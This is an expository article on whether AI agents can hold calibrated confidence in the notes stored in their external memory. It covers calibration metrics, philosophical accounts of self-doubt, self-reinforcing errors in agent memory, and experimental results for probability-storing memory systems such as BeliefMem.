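# Calibrated self-doubt: whether AI agents can be uncertain about their own stored beliefs

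## Stored beliefs, confidence and calibration

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, also chooses actions, such as searching files, calling other software, sending messages or placing orders. A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so developers give many agents a memory, a store of written notes outside the model that the agent fills during one task and consults in a later one. Each note is a stored belief, or entry, such as "the customer's shipping address is 14 Elm Street". The agent will usually treat an entry as fact when it comes up again, but the entry may have been false from the start or become outdated since the agent wrote it.

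An agent has calibrated self-doubt if its confidence in each stored belief matches how often such beliefs turn out to be true. Calibration is an old idea (Glenn Brier published his score for probability forecasts in a weather journal in 1950), but work applying it to agents' notes is recent and scarce. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, classified 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents and found few methods designed specifically for doubt about memory. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, similarly argues that an agent doing science needs confidence levels alongside its facts, and that most current memory systems handle these poorly or not at all.

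### From a conversation to an action

Memory systems differ in their details, but most share four steps: extract, store, retrieve, act. One example is Mem0, which Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) described in *Mem0*. Suppose a customer tells an online shop's agent, "I'm at 14 Elm Street for now, please send the mugs there."

In the extraction step, a language model receives the newest pair of messages, a running summary of the conversation and some recent messages (ten in the developers' experiments). It then writes short candidate facts, such as "Customer's shipping address is 14 Elm Street". Because the model rewrites the original message, it may drop the words "for now".

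*Store.* The system looks up existing entries close in meaning to the candidate (again ten in the experiments), and the model picks one of four operations: add the new fact, update an old entry with it, delete an entry that it contradicts, or do nothing. If the store held an earlier address, it should be removed at this step. But the check runs only when a new statement arrives, so if a customer moves house and doesn't mention it, the entry stays unchanged. Du recommends that the system also record the time, the source, the task and a confidence value at this point. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such an entry as its running example: a shipping address that the user gave sixty days ago, that nothing has contradicted, and that has a recorded confidence of 0.72.

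*Retrieve.* Two months later the customer orders again. The system converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and compares it with the embeddings of the entries. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) writes the conventional rule as

$$\mathcal{E}^*(q) = \text{top-}K_{\,e_i \in \mathcal{E}}\ \text{sim}(e_i, k_q),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of entries and $k_q$ is the question $q$ or some keywords drawn from it. The $K$ closest entries go forward. Nothing else about them enters the formula.

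*Act.* The system pastes those entries into the model's prompt next to the request, and the model writes a reply or fills in the address field of a shipping order.

Du puts the whole cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).$$

The action $a_t$ depends on the current input $x_t$, what the reading function $\mathcal{R}$ retrieves from memory $M_t$, and the agent's goals $g_t$. The writing function $\mathcal{U}$ then computes the next memory state from the current one, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. Because the action is an input to $\mathcal{U}$, it affects what the agent stores. If the parcel goes to the wrong house and no complaint reaches the agent, the wrong address stays in memory.

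An agent may also retrieve an entry without using it. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tracked individual entries through 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent built on the model GPT-6 Luna, with three memory systems and 500 software repair tasks. Depending on the memory system, 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant to the task. The agent neither acted on nor mentioned 51.3% to 79.7% of the relevant ones. These figures are estimates, because a second language model rated the entries, with access to the correct repair. Still, they give reason not to infer an agent's behaviour from the contents of its store, including any doubt recorded there. Xu and colleagues withheld from the judging model all confidence scores that existed only in the log of memory operations, because the agent had never seen them. A value of 0.72 in a database column can't affect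 the shipping order unless some part of the system reads it.

### Notes outside the model, knowledge inside it

Agents also draw on what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the billions of numerical parameters that determine its output. Surveys such as *AI Meets Brain* (2025) count this as a kind of memory, alongside the context window (the text in front of the model at a given moment) and the external memory bank. The difference between weights and external memory matters a great deal for self-doubt, because an external entry is a separate object that can carry a date, a source and a confidence score. As Du remarks, nobody can point to the place in the weights where a customer's birthday is stored. Correcting or deleting it there is expensive and unreliable, so most deployed agents keep such facts in stores that people can inspect.

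Most research on whether language models "know what they know" concerns facts in the weights, and its findings may not carry over to entries in an agent's memory. Training may have given a model some basis for being more sure of the capital of France than of the capital of a medieval duchy, but it gave the model no information about whether a particular customer has moved since August. To judge whether a stored address is still correct, the agent has to use the entry's history or ask.

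### Three different numbers called "confidence"

The word covers at least three quantities in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they mean.

One is the model's confidence in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe three ways to observe it. A model generates text in small units called tokens and assigns each a probability, so the product of those probabilities gives a score for the whole answer:

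$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number ("I am 80% sure"), or watch for hedging and refusals. These measures can disagree, and all of them can indicate high confidence when the stored address is wrong. If a clerk asks which address is on file, "14 Elm Street" is the correct answer, and a model with that entry in its prompt should be nearly certain of it, even though the customer may have moved out in September.

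Another is the relevance score of a retrieved entry. *PreCoMem* (2026), a memory design for dialogue agents, computes its main similarity signal as

$$s_{\text{sem}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \cos(\mathbf{e}(u_t), \mathbf{e}(c(m)))\bigr),$$

with $\mathbf{e}(u_t)$ the embedding of the user's message and $\mathbf{e}(c(m))$ that of the entry's text. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and so it looks like a probability. It isn't one. *Keep It InMind* (2026) describes retrieval systems in general as relying on a score computed from the query alone, and neither the query nor the text of the entry changes when the customer moves, so an address that scored 0.94 the day before the move scores 0.94 the day after. Some designs add other ingredients. The Generative Agents system of 2023, in Du's account, weighs similarity together with recency and a self-assessed importance. Recency probably has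 some connection with truth, since old addresses are wrong more often than new ones, but a misheard address from yesterday would still outrank a correct one from last year. Xu and colleagues made the separation explicit in their instructions for judging entries: a claim can be relevant to the task and false.

The third quantity is the probability that the entry is true, given everything known about where it came from and what has happened since. Only this quantity measures doubt about a stored belief. Wang and colleagues estimate the probability that a claim is incorrect from how recent the entry is, its source, its consistency with other entries, its position in the network of memories, and signals from the model. The model's reported confidence is one of these inputs, but they don't treat it as the probability itself because earlier work found such reports informative but too high. *PreCoMem*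 also gives each memory item a confidence weight and keeps it separate from the similarity signals.

A stored value can be labelled a probability without being calibrated. *Belief Memory* (2026) presents a system that stores a value called "prob" with every conclusion, but describes these values as "confidence scores used for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities". Whether such scores can be read as probabilities depends on how closely they match how often the conclusions turn out to be correct, which can be tested with standard measures.

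### Measuring the match

Write $c$ for the confidence attached to an entry and $Y$ for its truth, with $Y = 1$ if the entry is true and $Y = 0$ if it is false. Confidence is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ in use: of the entries at 0.8, 80% are true. This is a property of groups. A perfectly calibrated 0.8 on the Elm Street entry leaves open whether the customer lives there.

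An agent's store might hold 100 entries, each tagged with a confidence level. If 60 entries are tagged 0.9 and 45 of them are true, the tag is too high, because only 75% are true. If the other 40 are tagged 0.6 and 24 of them are true, that tag is exactly right, because 24 is 60% of 40.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. It sorts the entries into $M$ bins by confidence and weights each bin $B_m$ by its share of all $N$ entries:

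$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{acc}$ is the fraction of entries in the bin that are true, and $\text{conf}$ is the average confidence of all entries in the bin. For the example, $0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.09$. The bins are obvious when there are only two tags, but with continuous scores the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method ranks best.

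The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and truth:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - Y_i)^2.$$

At 0.9 confidence, the squared error is 0.01 for a true entry and 0.81 for a false one; at 0.6, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is $45 \times 0.01 + 15 \times 0.81 + 24 \times 0.16 + 16 \times 0.36 = 22.2$ over 100 entries, so the score is 0.222, where lower is better.

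Now suppose the system gives up on telling entries apart and tags all 100 at 0.69. Since 69 of them are true, the store is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. It is also useless to anyone who wants to know which entries to check. What has gone missing is discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates true entries from false ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect item at random, bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, and the AUROC is how often the bet wins. Many entries in the example share a tag, so ties matter, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives each of them half credit:

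$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-),$$

where $c^+$ belongs to a true entry and $c^-$ to a false one. There are $69 \times 31 = 2{,}139$ possible pairs. The true entry has the higher tag in 720 of them and the same tag in 1,059, which gives 0.584, a little better than a coin flip.

| Tags on the same 100 entries | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for sixty, 0.6 for forty | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.584 |
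| 0.69 for all | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 for sixty, 0.6 for forty | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.584 |

The uninformative tag does better than the original pair on both the Brier score and ECE. A decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy (1973) shows why. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the tags separate easy cases from hard ones, plus a term fixed by the overall share of true entries. For the original tags that is $0.0135 - 0.0054 + 0.2139$. The overconfidence at 0.9 raises the score by more than the separation lowers it. But a person with time to check forty entries would still do better with the original tags, because the forty tagged 0.6 contain 16 errors, compared with about 12 in forty picked at random. Recalibration, which corrects each tag using its track record, removes the penalty without changing the ranking, as the last row of the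 table shows.

Wang and colleagues found something similar on simulated assistant tasks, where the ECE and Brier score for raw confidence were both 0.319. The two measures coincide when every confidence value is 0 or 1, so the raw confidence was probably close to all-or-nothing. After they fitted a correction on past cases, the ECE fell by about three quarters, to 0.082, and the Brier score by only a third, to 0.209. The corrected confidence is far better calibrated, but a Brier score of 0.209 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single entry.

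All of these measures need someone to determine whether each entry is true, which for an address means true on the day the agent uses it. That is more work than marking a quiz, but it can't be the whole reason figures are rare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, even though most of the benchmarks in those reports already had correctness labels. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

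### What the evidence has to answer

Three questions follow for agents that act on their notes. The first is whether the agent can represent doubt, meaning that a number or a tentative phrase gets into the store, survives there, and is still attached to the entry when the model reads it. The second is whether that doubt matches reliability, in both calibration and discrimination. The third is whether it changes what agents and people do, such as whether the agent confirms the address before it ships something valuable, and whether the shop's staff check again when the agent flags an address.

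Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. A memory system can attach a confidence of 0.9 to everything it stores, regardless of how reliable each entry is. It can also store well-calibrated probabilities that never reach the agent's prompt. In both cases, the agent still sends the parcel to Elm Street.

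## What theory requires of a believer that doubts itself

Decision theory had a way to represent doubt about an unseen world long before anyone built agents on language models. It describes the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state that the agent can't see, the agent's actions may change that state, and the agent receives only observations that depend on it, such as error messages or a customer's remarks. The agent's belief state is a probability for each possible state. *Belief Memory*, which takes the framework from a 1998 paper by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra, writes it as

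$$b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}),$$

where $o_{1:t}$ stands for all observations so far and $a_{1:t-1}$ for all past actions. An agent that has this distribution can throw away the history, because nothing else in the history would help it choose its next action. Du gives an agent's memory the same role, and adds that agents built on language models only approximate the exact calculation, through summaries and searchable notes.

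### What a single conclusion leaves out

Suppose an agent calls a web service, API X, and gets three timeouts in a row. Either the provider has retired the service, or it has limited the agent's calls for the day and will lift the limit overnight. Say the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for retirement and 0.4 for the limit. Most memory systems would store only the likelier conclusion, as something like "API X failed". *Belief Memory* points out that this discards the alternatives and their probabilities.

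The loss matters the next morning, when the agent has to decide whether to try API X. If trying it takes one minute, and a working API X would save twenty minutes over the slower alternative, then trying it saves $0.4 \times 20 - 1 = 7$ minutes on average. If the probability of retirement were 0.99, trying it would lose 0.8 minutes on average, and the agent should skip it. The system would store the same sentence in both cases, so an agent that reads it can't tell which case it is in.

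An agent that stores a belief as a bare sentence, without a probability, also can't weigh new evidence properly. Suppose the provider's status page now reports normal operation, and such a report is four times as likely if the service still exists as if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the 0.4 should rise to about 0.73, but a probability of 0.01 should rise only to about 0.04. Without a stored probability, the agent can't calculate either update. It can ignore the report or replace "API X failed" with "API X is operational". If it replaces the entry, *Belief Memory* notes, the next temporary error will flip it back.

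A belief state also changes when the agent observes nothing. If 2% of a shop's customers move house each month, a probability of 0.95 that an address is right should fall to $0.95 \times 0.98^6 \approx 0.84$ after six months without news, whereas a stored sentence giving the address stays the same.

No real agent can maintain a complete belief state, because nobody can list every conclusion that might be true of a customer, and updating them all after each observation would take too much computation. But an agent can keep the few alternatives that would change what it does, such as the 0.4 alternative in the example.

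### Self-reinforcing error

Losing the 0.4 could be a small, temporary mistake if the agent soon found out that API X was working. Du and *Belief Memory* both argue that the agent often won't find out, because the false entry changes what it observes.

On Monday the rate limit causes three timeouts, and the agent writes "API X failed". The limit ends that night. On Tuesday the agent gets a similar task, retrieves the entry and uses the slower service. The task succeeds, and the agent records that it avoided API X because API X had failed. On Wednesday it retrieves both notes and does the same again. By Friday there are five entries about the failure of API X, all based on Monday's three timeouts.

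The week gave the agent no further evidence of failure. It made no calls after Monday, so it would have seen no successful calls whether or not API X worked. An observation that is equally likely either way should not change the probability. The error grows only if the system treats something else as support, such as the number of entries that agree or the time an entry has gone without contradiction. Neither is evidence when the agent's own behaviour has made contradiction impossible.

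The argument needs three premises. First, the entry has to affect the agent's choice, which isn't guaranteed, as Xu and colleagues found with their coding agent. Second, the avoided action has to be the only way to learn the truth, so a status page that the agent reads every day would break the loop. Third, nothing else can prompt a retry, such as an expiry date on the entry or an instruction from the user. Where all three hold, the error can last as long as the entry does. Du warns that the damage grows with the agent's lifetime, because one false lesson can influence thousands of later decisions. The argument shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

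It also implies that the agent will correct some false beliefs more readily than others. If it falsely believes that API X works, it will call the API and discover the error, but if it falsely believes that API X is broken, it won't call it and so won't find out. Over time, the false beliefs that survive will tend to be those that lead the agent to avoid something.

Du's partial remedy is to make the agent cite specific past events for each lesson, for example three recorded failures of API X. A person can then inspect the basis for the lesson, but a lesson based on Monday's timeouts would pass this test. *Belief Memory* instead proposes storing rival conclusions with a score for each. Even an agent that uses these scores may never retry API X if it considers one task at a time. At a 0.04 chance that API X works, a single attempt loses 0.2 minutes on average. But an agent that expects fifty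 more such tasks should compare the one minute an attempt takes with the expected saving across all of them, which is $0.04 \times 50 \times 20 = 40$ minutes. In a POMDP, the best policy takes this value of information into account, so the agent sometimes tests a belief that it thinks is probably true.

### A thousand entries at 0.95

An agent might be expected to notice that something in its memory is wrong. It can, but this turns out to give it very little guidance. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, described the problem for authors of books. An author believes each statement in her book, $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, or she wouldn't have written it. Reviewers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false:

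$$\neg(s_1 \wedge s_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge s_n).$$

Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true. Makinson's tentative answer was that the example shows each belief is rational, but not that the whole set is. The paradox appears only if one infers the second from the first. He admitted that the author's position as a whole is then not rational, and that she would have to change some beliefs to make it so, though she has no basis for choosing which.

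With probabilities, the contradiction goes away. Take an agent with 1,000 entries, each with a 0.95 chance of being true, independently of the others. On average 50 of them are false, and the number will usually lie between about 36 and 64. The chance that all are true is

$$0.95^{1000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-23}.$$

So the agent can be practically certain that its memory contains errors and still have good reason to rely on any particular entry. The tiny probability that every entry is true assumes that errors are independent, though the average of 50 errors does not. If all 1,000 entries came from a single document that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that all are true would be 0.95.

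Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, argues that a rule many people would accept is unreliable for uncertain conclusions: if A and B are each safe to assume, so is "A and B". For example, if an agent's entries are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, a plan that needs 14 of them to be true has less than an even chance of meeting that condition ($0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$). An agent that treats every entry above some threshold as a fact will therefore be overconfident in its longer plans, even if every single probability is right.

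A standing notice that "some of these notes may be wrong" is the agent's version of the preface. It is true, but like a tag of 0.69 on every entry, it doesn't separate the entries more likely to be wrong from the rest. To decide which address to check, the agent has to doubt particular entries.

### The recalibration principle

Doubting one particular belief of one's own is harder to make sense of than doubting a large collection. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Sherrilyn Roush's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows this with a modest form of self-doubt. Suppose a believer is more than 99% confident of some claim $q$, and is certain that she is. She also thinks there is more than a 5% chance that she is highly confident of $q$ and $q$ is false. Since she is certain that she is highly confident, she must think there is more than a 5% chance that $q$ is false. Her confidence in $q$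 is then below 95%, which contradicts the starting point. It seems that a coherent believer who knows her own mind can't doubt herself even this much.

Roush's way out, which she first published in a 2009 paper called "Second-Guessing", is to keep two kinds of probability apart. One is the believer's confidence, $P$. The other is an objective probability, $\mathrm{PR}$, which is a fact about the world that people can investigate. A calibration curve connects them:

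$$\mathrm{PR}(q \mid P(q) = x) = y.$$

When the believer has confidence $x$ in $q$, the objective probability of $q$ is $y$. Someone can now hold $q$ at 0.9, be almost certain that she does, and think it likely that the claims she holds at 0.9 are true only 75% of the time. Nothing in this is contradictory, because the 0.9 and the 0.75 belong to different functions. It is still a state she ought to leave, and the recalibration principle tells her how:

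$$P\bigl(q \mid P(q) = x \;\wedge\; \mathrm{PR}(q \mid P(q) = x) = y\bigr) = y.$$

The condition contains two facts, that her confidence is $x$ and that the objective probability is $y$ whenever her confidence is $x$. Together they suggest that the objective probability of $q$ is $y$. By David Lewis's Principal Principle, a person who knows the objective probability of something should adopt it as her confidence, so her confidence should be $y$.

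In the earlier example, 45 of the 60 entries tagged 0.9 were true, so an agent that knows this record should hold them at 0.75. Self-doubt in this sense can also raise confidence. If entries tagged 0.6 had turned out true 80% of the time, then by the same principle the agent should become more confident in them.

The agent has only an estimate of the curve. Forty-five out of 60 is compatible with a long-run rate between about 63% and 84%. If the agent considers 0.75 and 0.9 equally likely to be the curve's true value, it should hold the entry at their average, 0.825. Some philosophers object that averaging hides how unsure the believer is about her own reliability. The average is enough for a single decision to ship a parcel, but deciding whether to collect more evidence about the agent also requires the spread, which is missing from a memory that stores only 0.825.

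### Objections to recalibration

One complaint is that a believer who goes by her track record stops paying attention to her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses an example by Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz. Anton and Ana look at the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes $q$, and Ana wrongly concludes not-$q$. Both then learn that people in their condition get such questions right 60% of the time. If each becomes 60% confident in their own conclusion, Ana ends up as confident as Anton despite reasoning badly. Sliwa and Horowitz prefer a rule on which both should be 60% confident of $q$, because the evidence favours $q$. Roush replies that Ana can't follow this rule, because she doesn't know that she misread the evidence. In Roush's version, the evidence still matters because it fixes the believer's initial confidence, which determines the point on the curve that applies.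 This doesn't give Anton any advantage over an equally confident Ana, and for an agent's memory it probably shouldn't, because a system that misread a conversation when it wrote an entry can't use a rule that starts from the correct reading.

#### Who checks the correction?

If the agent can't trust its 0.9, why should it trust the process that turned 0.9 into 0.75? A second process could check the first, and a third the second, without end. Schoenfield (2025) considers a version of this worry in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* but doesn't share it, because a believer can treat some complicated reasoning as open to doubt without treating every inference that way. Roush similarly accepts that a person has to take some features of rationality for granted to resolve a doubt at all.

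For numerical confidence, arithmetic also stops the regress after one step. Once the agent has moved the 60 entries to 0.75, 75% of the entries at that level are true, so applying the same record again changes nothing. The record itself may still be small, out of date or unrepresentative. Another layer of doubt won't fix that, though new outcomes might.

#### Which record?

The beliefs held at 0.9 are a very mixed group. Suppose the 60 entries consist of 40 customer names, of which 36 are true, and 20 addresses, of which 9 are true. Accuracy across the whole group is 0.75, but a name should be held at 0.9 and an address at 0.45. One could narrow the group further, to addresses older than two months or to students' addresses. Each narrower group resembles the entry in question more closely but contains fewer cases, until only the Elm Street entry is left and there are no past cases from which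 to estimate its accuracy.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the recalibration principle doesn't solve it. Formally, Roush's curve belongs to one proposition and one believer. She grants that nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of such a curve, so anyone applying it in practice has to use the record of similar beliefs and decide what counts as similar. Roush (2017), in *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, adds that the principle inherits a restriction from Lewis's principle: it holds only where the believer has no "inadmissible" information. A person who knows that a coin is fair should give heads 0.5, but not after seeing how it landed. Likewise, an agent that has just read an email from the customer about her new flat shouldn't hold the old address at 0.75, regardless of the record. Choosing a group and deciding which extra information should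 override it are largely the same task, which requires knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that moving dates matter for addresses but hardly at all for names.

#### May a believer treat itself as an instrument?

Recalibration corrects a belief the way a careful user corrects a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people may treat their own beliefs this way. If they do, it seems they can't trust their own convictions over someone else's unless they already had reason to think themselves more reliable. White finds this troubling but argues that it may be less bad than it looks. The rule seems sensible for agents. If the agent's note gives Elm Street and the shop's database gives Oak Avenue, the agent should compare how often each source has been right, and should not favour the note just because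 it wrote it.

Everyday life gives people many reasons to take this outside view. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, lists lack of sleep or oxygen, alcohol and emotional ties among things known to impair judgement. In an earlier example of his, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then sees that she is at 10,500 feet, where thin air can impair reasoning without the person noticing. Philosophers call the altimeter reading higher-order evidence, because it bears on how well she handled her other evidence. It has no bearing on the fuel, so a colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to doubt it. Christensen thinks that the pilot has to set her calculation aside, but that if it was good, she then fails to give her evidence the weight it deserves. Roush replies in the entry that the altimeter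 gives the pilot reason to think she doesn't know whether the calculation is good, and that she may have no obligation to follow it.

Schoenfield works out when the comparison with instruments holds. Let $p$ be the believer's probability for a claim before she takes a reading, and $r$ the chance that the instrument reads correctly, whether the claim is true or false. After a positive reading, her probability should be

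$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-r)}.$$

If the instrument is no better than chance, $r = 0.5$ and the formula gives $p$. So a person who was 80% sure that a wall was red, looked at it, and then learned that her colour vision is useless should go back to 80%, not drop to 50%. With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.75$, the result is 0.92, so the instrument's reliability is not the probability that the claim is true. Here $r$ is how often the instrument gives a positive reading when the claim is true, while recalibration uses how often the claim is true when the believer has a certain confidence. An agent that confuses the two will leave out what it knew beforehand.

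This works for eyesight and testimony, but Schoenfield argues that it fails when the doubt is about what the evidence supports. Suppose the pilot treats her judgement "the gauges support my having enough fuel" as a reading. A useless reading would return her to 0.5 only if she started at 0.5 on whether the gauges support that conclusion or the opposite one. But someone that undecided about what the gauges support should also be at 0.5 about having enough fuel, even after seeing the gauges, which means that the gauges alone support neither conclusion. Once she realises this, she can't sincerely judge that they support one, so she has no reading to correct.

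Schoenfield suggests that the pilot treat her considered opinion as an expert's opinion about the fuel itself. In forming her quick, unreflective view, she can then defer to that opinion, or stop deferring when she learns about the thin air. Most stored beliefs present no such difficulty because they are testimony, such as an address that a customer gave. But an entry like "the logs show that API X is retired" records a judgement about evidence. For such an entry, the agent can follow the same advice and ask how often APIs that it judged retired really were retired. Roush's principle needs only that frequency, so the correction is the same whether the agent misread the logs or the logs were misleading.

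### Outcomes the agent never sees

Every reply so far has relied on a record of which beliefs turned out true. An agent gets this record mostly by acting on its beliefs, for example when it ships a parcel to an address and the parcel arrives, or when it calls an API and gets an answer. It may never learn whether the beliefs it doesn't act on are true.

With $Y$ and $c$ again standing for an entry's truth and its confidence, let $A = 1$ if the agent learns the outcome and $A = 0$ if it doesn't. The rate that recalibration needs is a weighted average of two others:

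$$\Pr(Y{=}1 \mid c) = \Pr(Y{=}1 \mid c, A{=}1)\Pr(A{=}1 \mid c) + \Pr(Y{=}1 \mid c, A{=}0)\Pr(A{=}0 \mid c).$$

The agent can estimate everything here except $\Pr(Y{=}1 \mid c, A{=}0)$, the share of true entries among those whose outcome it never sees. Suppose it holds 100 entries at 0.9 confidence. It acts on 60 of them and finds that 54 are true, which is 90%. The other 40 are warnings like "API X failed", which it obeys and so never tests. If all 40 are true, the overall rate is 94%, and if none are, it is 54%. If half are true, the right confidence for all 100 entries is 0.74, even though the agent's record shows perfect calibration. Observing another thousand outcomes for entries it acts on would make the 90% estimate more precise but give it no information about the warnings.

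The bias can also run the other way. Customers complain about lost parcels more often than they write to confirm a delivery. If 54 of 60 parcels arrive, but the shop hears only from five customers whose parcels were lost and two whose parcels arrived, the reported success rate is two in seven. Counting silence as success avoids this but overstates the success rate, because some customers never report a lost parcel.

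According to Roush's entry, the effects of misleading evidence about one's reliability will disappear in the long run if the world isn't systematically deceptive. But this requires evidence to keep arriving, and an agent that has stopped calling API X gets no more evidence from it. The agent can't make up for this by grading its untested notes itself. The entry describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable but judges each of his diagnoses correct because he is confident in it, and so appears to have an excellent record. An agent does much the same if it asks a model to grade its old notes and gives the model only those notes to go on.

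To estimate the missing term, the agent has to test a random selection of beliefs that it has no other reason to act on. If it tested only the warnings that already looked doubtful, the result wouldn't apply to the others. If it checked 20 of the 40 warnings at random and found 10 true, its estimate of the overall rate would be near 74%, give or take several points. The time and money needed depend on the belief. Retrying API X on one working day in twenty takes about a minute a month. Sending parcels to addresses that the agent believes are out of date would be expensive, so it can ask the customer instead.

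## System experiments with memories that store probabilities

Several memory systems from 2026 keep the probabilities that ordinary ones discard. Two of them, BeliefMem and Nous, were tested on LoCoMo, a benchmark in which a system reads long conversations between two people and answers questions about them. The results seem to conflict. BeliefMem's score fell by almost half when it was limited to one conclusion per topic, but Nous scored about the same when its probability calculation was replaced with a rule that keeps the newest value.

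### How BeliefMem updates a belief

BeliefMem, the system presented in *Belief Memory*, files its entries by attribute, such as "status of API X" or "customer's shipping address", and can keep several candidate conclusions under each, every one with its own score. After a session, a language model rewrites the conversation as 14 to 20 short facts and gives each a number for how strongly the session supports it. Unlike the probabilities in a belief state, the scores for one attribute don't have to add up to 1, because the developers didn't want a well-supported candidate to lose points whenever the system added a rival.

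If the conclusion is new, the system moves its number into the range from 0.7 to 0.9 and stores it. If the conclusion is already there with score $p$, the system raises the score by a rule called noisy-OR,

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\bigl(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\; 0.99\bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the new evidence. If the new fact conflicts with a stored candidate, that candidate drops to 0.25, and the system keeps the earlier value as history.

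Noisy-OR treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance to establish the conclusion, so the conclusion fails only if every piece fails. Suppose "14 Elm Street" enters at 0.7 and the agent then finds three more pieces of evidence for it, each of strength 0.7. The score rises to $1 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.91$, then to 0.973. The third piece would raise it to 0.992, but the score is capped at 0.99. A score that high is reasonable if the customer gave her address four separate times. But the rule doesn't account for whether pieces of evidence share a source, so the score would rise just as much if she gave it once and the agent then found three copies of her message. An agent that keeps writing "avoided API X because it had failed" could raise the score of its own error to 0.99, if the model counts those notes as support.

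The other two rules also have odd effects. A customer might write, "I may be moving to Oak Avenue, not sure yet." If the model gives this a strength of 0.3, the lower limit raises it to 0.7, and the score no longer reflects her doubt. Meanwhile Elm Street falls from 0.99 to 0.25, however often she had confirmed it. If she then mentions Elm Street once more at strength 0.7, it rises to 0.775 and Oak Avenue falls to 0.25. Taken literally, the rules always rank the most recently supported candidate first. A system that overwrites old values would do the same, except that here the losing candidate stays in memory where the agent can see it.

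When the agent needs an attribute, BeliefMem retrieves up to four candidates and puts them in the prompt with their scores. Many designs fail to include this uncertainty in the prompt.

### BeliefMem's results

The developers graded LoCoMo answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale up to 100. They also used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it somewhere. The table includes several ablations, versions of the system with one part removed.

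| System | LoCoMo, average F1 (GPT-4o-mini) | ALFWorld, tasks solved (Qwen3-Next-80B) |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.38 | 59.88% |
| All candidates shown, scores hidden | 28.50 | 51.77% |
| One conclusion kept per attribute | 22.58 | 28.71% |
| Existing entries never updated | 20.38 | 40.81% |
| Mem0 | 35.20 | 39.81% |
| ReadAgent (stores summaries) | 9.18 | 54.03% |

BeliefMem has the best average on both tests, but its lead is smaller than the table shows. The Mem0 figure comes from a rerun by BeliefMem's developers. Mem0's own developers published scores that average 40.99, which leaves a lead of 1.4 points. With the larger model GPT-4o, BeliefMem scored 42.87 and the rerun of Mem0 scored 39.66.

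For ALFWorld, BeliefMem built its memory from records of expert play, and its best average used 1,500 of the 3,000 records. It solved 52.5% of the tasks with 1,000 records and 53.3% with 2,000, both slightly below ReadAgent. Because its score changes by six or seven points between neighbouring memory sizes, its six-point lead over ReadAgent at 1,500 records is weak evidence that it is better. The test had 274 episodes, so chance alone gives each system's score a standard error of about three points. BeliefMem's 20-point lead over Mem0 is much harder to attribute to chance.

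The game also doesn't test whether BeliefMem prevents self-reinforcing error, the main reason for building it. The developers filled the memory before the evaluation began, so the agent's actions in the game couldn't strengthen or correct an entry. A separate experiment comes closer. The developers picked 102 badly wrong entries and ran ten updates on each, drawing at random from helpful and misleading observations. BeliefMem put the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory with single conclusions, and needed 4.75 updates on average. This is evidence that the system can recover once it receives corrections, but the agent in the API X story receives none because it has stopped calling the API.

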